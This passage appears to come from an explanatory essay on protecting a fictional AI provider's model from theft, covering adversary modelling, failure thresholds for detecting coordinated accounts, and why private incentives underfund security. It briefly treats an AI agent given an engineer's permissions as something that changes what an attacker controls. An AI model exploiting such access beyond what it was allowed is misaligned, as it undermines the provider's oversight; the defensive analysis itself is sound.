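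The more sensible approach is to assume the worst about anything the attacker can change easily, and to estimate anything that costs them money or exposes them. An intruder can easily change the encoding, choose different tokens or wait until the weekend, so a defence shouldn't depend on guessing any of these. Running another 20,000 accounts, compromising a separately managed verifier or keeping an operation going for two more years is expensive and risks discovery. The team can estimate these, as long as it writes down the point at which the defence fails and watches for signs that an attacker is getting close.

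For the fictional provider, that point is 2% of traffic going to accounts that might belong together. If its account checks find a group receiving 1%, the team should reconsider the whole adversary model, even if every response passed the replay. The team should also reconsider it when the provider enables image generation, starts using a new cloud company or gives an AI agent an engineer's permissions, because each one alters what an attacker can control.

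A provider that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is worth $1 billion to the company and the agency has a 2% chance of stealing it each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a defence that costs $50 million a year looks like a bad investment even if it works perfectly. But this calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, for which the provider may never have to pay. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind existing security regimes set them up because they didn't think market forces alone would produce adequate protection. By the same reasoning, a company can sensibly decide for itself how to stop the engineer, but the public has a stake in whether it must also stop the agency.
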